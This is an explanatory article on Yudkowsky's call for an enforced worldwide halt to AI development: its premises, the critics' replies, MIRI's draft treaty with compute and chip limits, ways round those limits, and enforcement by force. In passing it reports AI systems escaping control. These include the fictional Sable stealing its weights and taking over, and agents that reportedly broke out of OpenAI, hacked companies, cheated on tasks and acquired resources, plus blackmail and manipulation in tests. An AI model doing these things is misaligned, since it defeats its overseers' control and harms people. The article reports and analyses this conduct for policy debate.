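# Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down": the proposal for an enforced worldwide halt to AI development

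## What Yudkowsky called for, and why he says nothing less would do

"Shut it all down" is a proposal by the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for governments to stop all large AI training runs, everywhere and with no end date, and to back the stop with force. He made it on 29 March 2023 in a TIME opinion piece, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares argued the same case at length in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For about two decades, MIRI's staff did technical research on making advanced AI safe. They turned mainly to policy and public communication from mid-2023, according to MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

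An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation, often months long, that sets those numbers. Developers do this on thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved (most are GPUs, originally graphics processors). Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky fears superintelligence, which does not exist yet, and does not claim that today's chatbots could kill everyone.

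The op-ed was a reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little" to solve the problem. The letter focused on AI that competes with humans, but he worried about what happens once AI is smarter than humans, and he saw no plan that six extra months would complete.

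Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computer farms used for training, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms become more efficient. They would track every GPU sold, sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only for biology, but offered to give up that exemption if it complicated matters. In an addendum two days later, he wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die.

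### The premises

Neither the op-ed nor the book sets out its argument in numbered steps. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Engineers grow AIs by training and do not design them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises the book's account: engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, then let a fairly simple algorithm adjust them against trillions of words. Nobody can read the resulting numbers and say what behaviour they encode, much as parents cannot read a child's character from its DNA.
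2. Nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals they choose. Training for success produces something that acts as if it wants things, in the sense in which a chess program "wants" to win. But which wants it ends up with is another matter. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and humans came out craving ice cream.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity. It would think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent technology that nobody had foreseen. It would need no hatred. As Soares put it to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".
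4. The first failure allows no second try, because nobody survives to learn from it.
5. Anyone who builds a superintelligence, anywhere, endangers everyone.
6. Alignment may take decades. AI research needed more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take "at least half that long".

All six depend on the assumption that superintelligence is possible and that somebody will build it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's short statement of the case, argues that AI progress has no natural stopping point at human level. Its example is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best.

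Yudkowsky argues that the halt has to be worldwide because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues roughly estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report from November 2025, that an American pause alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and an American-Chinese deal without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. Yudkowsky wants the halt to be indefinite because alignment is unsolved and nobody knows when it will be solved. He wants a halt rather than careful regulation because regulators mostly learn from accidents, and he thinks there would be no second try after a failure.

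The book's thesis applies only if the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, so in principle the halt could end once that understanding improves. The op-ed had similar wording, but the book makes this condition central. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted to stop training runs and shut down hardware, whereas the treaty he and his co-author proposed in 2025 would also end AI research that could lead to superintelligence. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and in 2023 his only answer to that was the falling cap. The underlying theory is older than either text. *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, traces the basic story to blogs and white papers of 2005 to 2008 and finds that it fills roughly the first two thirds of the book.

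### How hard is it to choose an AI's goals?

Most critics attack the comparison with evolution. The most detailed criticism comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that natural selection can only change the genome, which holds very little of what a grown brain contains, whereas gradient descent, the algorithm behind AI training, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is the better comparison, since a person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

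William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, also called the evolution analogy weak in his September 2025 review of the book. He further objected that the book conflates imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI with somewhat wrong goals could still prefer a bargain with humans to a war against them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that in the book's online supplement, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote. They argue that many different goals could make an AI act friendly now, and that most of them lead to outcomes nobody survives once a far more capable AI pursues them hard. As for upbringing, a LessWrong commenter, S.K., pointed out in a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay that cultures have long condemned extramarital sex, with mixed results.

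The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the analogy. Training shapes a system more precisely than natural selection does, and the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours needs more support than the example of humans' taste for ice cream. But greater precision does not make training reliable, and the critics have not shown that present methods would still work on a system much smarter than the people testing it. The remaining claim is roughly that nobody knows these methods work, which is weaker than the claim in the book's title but may still be enough to justify a halt.

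Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky had dismissed this idea in 2023 as having a future AI "do our AI alignment homework". In the book, he and Soares argue that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. In the supplement, they go further and claim that humans cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. Kraus finds that claim rather bold, and he does not think anyone can rule out a middle range of systems that are capable enough to help but safe enough not to kill anyone.

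The figure of three decades has the least support. Yudkowsky got it by halving the age of the field, not by estimating the work. In the discussion around *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, one participant also guesses, but lower, that five years would probably be enough to build a robustly corrigible AI (one that lets people correct it), given some way of measuring corrigibility and perhaps two or three major insights. The case for an indefinite halt depends only on nobody being able to promise a date, not on either number, but how much the world would give up by halting does depend on how long the work takes.

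### Would the AI win, and is there only one try?

Kraus also doubts that intelligence leads to victory as easily as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Three chapters of their book follow a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the Earth. People could strengthen every obstacle that Sable gets past. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could screen orders, and cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's memory and messages. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans could not steer those agents either, and that the agents might make deals with one another that exclude humans. This reply works only if alignment fails for AIs in general. If developers can align most AIs tolerably well, humanity is much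 less certain to lose to a single rogue AI, so the premise about defeat partly depends on the premise about goals.

The "one try" premise is the one most often misread. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a later one when it could. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which also cannot conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar middle range, where people can watch problems appear and fix them. They note that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and patching them. MacAskill likewise thought the argument assumed a sudden jump in capability.

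In MIRI's reply, Rob Bensinger wrote that the argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He argued that however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could win if it tried, and the methods for keeping it friendly will have been tested only on systems that could not. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

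The two regimes do differ, and some critics agree. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts this but doubts that the difference matters, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia. So the disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Slow progress strengthens the optimist's case, because the last safe system and the first dangerous one will then be more alike. But it doesn't help if an AI behaves well because it can tell it would lose. The comparisons to Mars and Australia don't settle which case applies.

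### Can evidence count against it?

Barnett and colleagues' gravest charge, the one in their title, is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits friendly AIs and hostile AIs equally well, which they say makes it closer to theology than to science. They point out that millions of people use AIs every day in situations the training never covered, and almost nobody catches one plotting mass murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk from a system trained to talk that way is weak evidence about what goes on inside it. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could cast a co-worker who brings cookies to the office as a possible poisoner. They also examined the six kinds of bad behaviour that the supplement offers as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and found all six recognisably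 human.

S.K. disputes the last point. Hardly any person would start playing Hitler because an employer told them not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and GPT-4o's fixation on spirals has no obvious human counterpart. Even if the drives were human, S.K. adds, that would be little comfort, given what humans have done to one another. S.K. explains the absence of murder plots by noting that no existing model could survive without people, so none had anything to gain by trying.

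The charge of unfalsifiability has some force, but it applies to both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that weak AIs will be mostly well behaved, but they expect strong ones to be lethal, while their critics expect them to be manageable. Good behaviour in weak AIs therefore cannot show which side is right. Evidence about how behaviour changes as capability grows could, and some evidence of this kind emerged in 2026.

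*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), written for the anniversary of the book's publication on 16 September, concludes that the world is a year closer to the outcome the book warns of. It recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet in May, that larger waves of activity followed in June, and that the agents hacked other companies in July. By its account, OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August the events turned out to be much worse than the first announcements implied. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chosen leaders and looked into their own mortality. It also describes a similar case in which an Anthropic model manipulated people. On 15 September, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) restated the thesis in milder form than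 the book's title, saying that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI by current methods, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone dies.

These incidents are evidence against the view that AIs do as they are told, and they fit the book's claim that training an AI to succeed makes it want things. They also fit the Mechanize essay. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, which is scoring well by means the developers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks, and humans also cheat and choose leaders. Nobody died, and the companies were able to try again. A critic can say this is the middle region that Barnett and colleagues described, where AIs sometimes slip out of control and people still have time to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that all of it happened on the safe side of the line they draw, with systems too weak to kill everyone, and that corrections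 made there may not hold for a stronger system.

The year's events also bear on another of Kraus's questions, what the world will do before superintelligence arrives. He found it implausible that a society with an AI as capable as Sable, able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, would be as oblivious to the danger as the book's fictional society is. By the autumn of 2026 people were far from oblivious. AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a slowdown, according to MIRI's own updates. But OpenAI's agents had been out on the internet for roughly two months before the public heard of it.

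### What a 10% risk would justify

The MIRI report's argument does not depend on the book's thesis. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that this alone is unacceptable. They argue that governments already impose strict safeguards, for instance in the nuclear industry, against dangers "hundreds of times less likely" that would kill millions of times fewer people.

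About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction comes to 830 million expected deaths. On the mildest reading of the nuclear comparison, the nuclear danger is 100 times less likely (0.1%) and would kill a million times fewer people (8,300), which comes to about eight expected deaths. If eight expected deaths justify costly regulation, then 830 million, a hundred million times as many, would seem to justify almost anything.

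The 10% figure is uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so most gave less, and Albergotti reports a median of 5% among nearly 3,000 experts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists individual guesses from "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust (Yann LeCun) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Some people who give a number mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, not literal extinction. Halving the figure still leaves 415 million expected deaths, so the argument does not depend on the exact number.

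More importantly, it leaves out that a halt might fail, and that superintelligence might still go wrong when work resumes, so a halt does not take the risk from 10% to zero. Suppose the halt has an even chance of holding, and that the risk falls to 2% if it holds and stays at 10% if it fails. The overall risk is then the average of the two, 6%, so the halt has removed four percentage points.

It also has costs. The report's authors list some themselves: lost benefits from AI, openings for authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and markets. Enforcement could cost lives as well. The lost benefits alone can be large if the halt is long. Over the 30 years that Yudkowsky suggested, the halt breaks even on lives now at stake when the AI it prevents would have saved this many people a year:

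| Effect of the halt on extinction risk | Expected deaths averted | Break-even over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0% | 830 million | about 28 million a year |
| 5% to 0% | 415 million | about 14 million a year |
| 10% to 6% | 332 million | about 11 million a year |

Around 60 million people die each year from all causes. For the halt to do more harm than good, advanced AI would have to prevent nearly half of those deaths in the first row, and fewer than a fifth in the last. The last figure is not absurd, given what AI companies hope to do in medicine. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the halt much the better choice in every row.

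The other omission is a comparison with milder measures. If a 10% risk is unacceptable, governments should do something drastic to lower it, but it doesn't follow that they should impose a halt. MIRI's staff do make the comparison. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that, of the governance scenarios they studied, only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI (2025) holds that even if one tightly controlled international project did all the frontier work and everyone else stopped, by far the most likely outcome "is that we all die". But MIRI's staff think alignment is out of reach for now. Someone who puts the risk at 10% presumably thinks alignment will probably work, and could expect a slower, supervised programme to lower the risk too, with fewer drawbacks than a halt.

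## How the halt would work: limits on chips, training and research

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* named its measures but gave no numbers for them. The book gave one, describing a cluster of eight chips as clearly safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets out the rest in fifteen articles, and the MIRI report revises that text. Both drafts describe their numbers as best guesses. They are less strict than the op-ed on hardware and stricter on research.

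| Op-ed, 2023 | Draft treaty | MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Close all large clusters | Clusters may run existing models under inspection | Same |
| Cap the computing power used in training | Fixed limits on training and post-training | Same limits, plus a list of permitted techniques |
| Lower the cap over the years | No schedule; a council majority can change it | No schedule; the US and China must both agree |
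| Track every GPU sold | Track new AI chips from the factory; small private stocks stay unmonitored | Same |
| No exceptions | Two thirds of the council can allow larger runs, for instance in medicine | A technical body can allow them unless the US or China objects |
| Nothing on research | Ban or supervise research that makes AI more capable or efficient | Same, with a narrower definition |

The biggest change is that large clusters would stay open. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version, in which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that still had its chips could move quickly. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track the hardware.

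The limits apply to armed forces too, but inspectors may treat sensitive sites differently. The report by Scher and colleagues gives foreign inspectors less physical access to these sites, and they admit that this could hurt the agreement if other countries see it as unfair.

### The training limits

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in a training run measures its size. The draft treaty sets these rules:

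- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.
- Countries must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, hand over the code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model along the way, and can pause the run if its abilities worry them.
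- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. They set the cap slightly below what strong models of August 2025 used, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, and GPT-4 was the first. The cap would therefore limit new models to less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

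Few people would have much reason to train a general-purpose model from scratch under that cap, since the older and larger models would remain in use. The post-training limit probably matters more in practice. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw those whose weights are public. The limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

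The drafts differ on medium-sized training runs. Under the treaty, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Under the report, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques from an approved list.

### Who sets the numbers

The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat executive council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Nobody would have a veto, so a majority could tighten a limit over American or Chinese objections. The report instead proposes a council that starts with only the United States and China, may add members later, and must make every decision unanimously. Scher and colleagues reason that these two countries dominate AI and that no agreement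 could work without them.

A mutual veto suits rivals who don't trust each other, but it makes the limits harder to tighten. In both drafts, the agency's director can lower the training cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it. The 15-seat council can do so by majority vote, while on a council of two, either government could restore the old cap by refusing.

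### What sixteen chips can do

Both drafts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a monitored facility. The definition includes chips in the same building, chips connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips that work together on one task.

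Sixteen H100s running at full speed with 16-bit numbers perform 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, FLOP per second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about a week, 10²³ takes 73 days and 10²⁴ takes two years. No real cluster sustains full speed, but Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and that a training run achieves half the doubled speed.

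An unmonitored cluster at the limit could therefore legally train a small model in a week, though models of that size have so far been harmless. Secretly breaking the main cap would take more than two years, and with 2025 methods the model would still be weaker than DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical". An illegal post-training run would be much easier. Someone with about $500,000 of hardware (the 2025 price of 16 H100s) could download a powerful model and pass the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

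The chip limit would barely affect ordinary users at first. The op-ed called for tracking every GPU, which would have included gaming cards, but the treaty calls only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home PC hardware, and that 16 are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university lab's cluster. The limit would therefore mainly affect university labs and small companies, which might have to move their machines to a monitored site and use them remotely.

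The definition of AI chips includes GPUs in general, and by MIRI's conversion, 16 H100s equal roughly 50 to 160 home PCs. Read literally, the rules could therefore treat a games studio or a university computer room as a covered cluster. The exact definition of an AI chip is left to an annex, which could fix this. The larger loss to the public is that general-purpose AI would mostly stop improving.

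### Finding the chips and watching them

Countries would have 120 days to register every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would then update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as broken and keep them.

Large sites are easy to find because satellites can see their substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. Finding smaller ones takes sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections and police work, and may become quite difficult below 100 chips. Scher and colleagues' timetable allows one day to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips, 10 days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the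 smallest.

That timetable contradicts the 120 days in their draft agreement. The difference matters because a hidden cluster of 50 H100s would need about eight months for a 10²⁴ run, so it could finish long before anyone expected to find it. Many chips are also missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. The treaty forbids owners to split up a cluster to escape the rules, but enforcing that ban would require detecting the split.

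New chips are easier to control because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy the chips or the equipment to make them.

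Inside the declared facilities, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training requires much faster connections between chips, so slow cables can prevent it while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

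Some of this technology now exists in early form. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six papers for a machine-learning workshop describes software that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use, without reading the data on it. Another of the papers shows that an auditor who knows the details of an operator's setup can reproduce a model's output exactly, which leaves less room to hide other work in small rounding differences. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that such tools must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. (He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

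The treaty also relies on people to expose violations that technical monitoring misses. It protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and obliges countries to offer them asylum. It also allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. A majority of the 15-seat council can order one, and the country must open the site within 24 hours, though it has a say in who the inspectors are. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

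The report requires both council members to agree to an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To make up for this, each would run its own intelligence effort and receive all the technical body's information. That should be enough to find a large data centre, but it is much less likely to reveal 50 chips in a military basement.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

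The op-ed relied on a falling cap to offset better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall at the same rate, or 243-fold over five years. It would then stand at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the treaty now requires a report. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in three days.

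The chip limit would have to shrink in the same way. It would start at 16 H100s, fall below one H100 after two and a half years, and reach the level of ordinary home PCs about one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress may also be much faster than threefold a year. In a December 2025 post, MIRI's governance team put "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, at perhaps 60-fold a year. Peter Barnett says estimates range from threefold to 60-fold. Five years at the top rate would lower the cap to what one H100 computes in about a second, so that rate presumably cannot last. But a single year at that rate would lower the cap to less than 2 × 10²² FLOP and the chip limit to roughly that of a home PC.

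Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They also worry that kinds of AI that don't rely on today's methods might need far less hardware.

The draft treaty therefore restricts work on better training methods, training spread over many sites, AI beyond machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would classify this research as either "controlled", which could continue under supervision, or "banned", which nobody could fund, teach or publish. The report limits the restrictions to work that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery.

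To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The treaty would also have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, but the report drops this measure. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. A secret project that hired many of them would be easy to notice. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

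The research ban is probably the weakest part of the design, and the limits on chips and training depend on it. An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the training cap would need to fall only 2.5-fold in five years. A harder problem is that AI systems may take over the research, and Barnett notes that rules aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective.

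### Ways around the training cap

A developer could spread one large training run over many small clusters connected through the internet. Robi Rahman of MIRI simulated this in a paper that MIRI summarises. He found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware too small to trigger monitoring. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's cap, would require less than $4 billion of equipment, and lower thresholds would cost less to exceed.

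At the upper end, only governments and very large companies could pay for that, but they are also the most likely to want a secret superintelligence project. Possible countermeasures include a smaller chip limit and a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also help spot unusual traffic, though Barnett doubts this would stop a competent adversary. The treaty would ban further research on distributed training, but AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing it.

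Another way around the cap is to train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could derail any policy that relies on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), a MIRI fellowship project, tested the idea on published benchmark results. To reach the same score on a set of hard science questions, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP had to produce about 14 times as many tokens (word fragments) as models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.6 million compared with 111,300.

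Longer thinking also stops helping after a point, and on the hardest tasks larger models tend to gain more from it. Longer thinking therefore weakens the cap but does not make it useless. Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about a related method, in which a model thinks for a long time to produce good training data for its successor. This gets cheaper every year as inference costs fall, though it is impossible to tell from public data whether companies are already doing it in a self-reinforcing loop.

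### Once a dangerous model exists

Letting clusters run existing models makes sense only if those models are safe. Scher and colleagues thought they were in August 2025, when it was not obvious that existing AIs could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and might find this impossible.

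Barnett expands on that warning. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100 GPUs (80 gigabytes each, or about 1.3 terabytes in total), so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hold such a model. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no developer can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters and check what their models were doing. Barnett thinks this may be "prohibitively difficult", and it could be effectively impossible if the weights were public.

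Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can do much of the work of building a more dangerous one, or if someone could modify it to do so, so a model could count as dangerous without being able to harm anyone directly. The judgement that existing models are safe to run is now more than a year old, and companies have since been racing to automate AI research. If that judgement no longer holds, governments would have to monitor everything the clusters run or switch them off, as the op-ed demanded in 2023. Switching them off would still not stop someone from running a copy of the model on sixteen hidden chips.

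## Enforcing the halt by force

In his TIME op-ed, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be prepared to use force against a country that ignores the worldwide ban. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, he wrote, they should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that diplomats should also state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

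Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons, bombing data centres in general, or attacks by private individuals. But in his sentence about nuclear exchange, he didn't specify who would fire first. Building a cluster would also be enough to trigger the use of force, whatever its owner planned to do with it.

Much of the coverage omitted these limits. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. Futurism described a call to shut AI down "by any means necessary". Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* left "rogue" out of the headline, though the article quoted the full phrase. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics included the word.

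### What Yudkowsky said he meant

On 30 March 2023 Yudkowsky replied to people who had called the op-ed an incitement to violence. He agreed that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He said he had written this plainly so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth this harm. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks zoning laws that block new housing are wrong and that the state ultimately enforces them with guns, but he does not endorse shooting the city councillor who upholds them.

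The next day he said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, because he thinks both world wars started when it was unclear what would make countries fight. If Russia expected the allies to back down and they struck anyway, the result could be a war that a clear warning would have prevented.

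Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent.

These clarifications show that Vice misreported him, but they don't make the policy much safer, because a nuclear exchange kills as many people whichever side starts it.

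### Attacks on AI companies

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and gunfire followed within three days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the authorities blamed the first attack on hatred of AI. According to Fortune (2026), the campaign group PauseAI said the suspect had posted about 34 messages on its online forum, none explicitly calling for violence.

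Yudkowsky (2026) responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that such attacks could not achieve what the attackers want, because AI progress does not depend on any one person or company. If one company collapsed, others would buy its share of Nvidia's chips, and if an executive changed their mind, the company would replace them. He wrote that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Attacks also reduce the public sympathy that the movement needs to win a treaty.

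This answers an argument in the Pirate Wires piece, which questions whether people who call abortion murder really believe it, since so few of them plant bombs, and questions the sincerity of people who predict doom from AI on the same grounds. But people who sincerely believe a disaster is coming still have no reason to do something that would not prevent it.

Yudkowsky argues that lawful force differs from unlawful force because people can predict and avoid it, since it comes from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn. A commenter on the post objected that states also use violence capriciously and make exceptions to their own rules. That is a fair worry about the treaty too, because a strike is predictable only if governments keep to the conditions they have announced.

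### What the draft treaty allows

Article XII of the draft on If Anyone Builds It uses the term "Protective Actions" for sabotage, seizure and military strikes. It works as follows:

1. A member state needs "credible evidence" that somebody, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of its rules, or is about to. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so evidence of an oversized training run is enough.
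2. Except in emergencies, the member first tries other means, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. If those fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical".
4. As soon as security permits, the attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
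5. It stops once the treaty's agency certifies that the work has ended, the owner verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. It may not use the action to annex territory, change a government or take resources.
6. Other members may not retaliate, or treat the strike as an act of aggression.
7. The executive council reviews the strike afterwards. If it finds the strike unjustified, it can call for sanctions against the attacker, among other penalties.

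Under the treaty, any single member can strike based on its own reading of the evidence, without a vote. A separate dispute procedure gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues keep the same deadlines in the MIRI report and hope they are short enough for states to wait for a ruling.

At the per-chip speed used earlier for sixteen chips, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training cap in about 28 hours and a hundred times the cap in about four months. With 2025 methods, the shorter run would not come close to superintelligence, but it would finish before the accused state had to explain itself. Sanctions usually take much longer than four months to change a government's mind. Unless intelligence agencies spot a cluster during construction, an enforcing government could plausibly call almost any serious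 case an emergency and skip the earlier steps.

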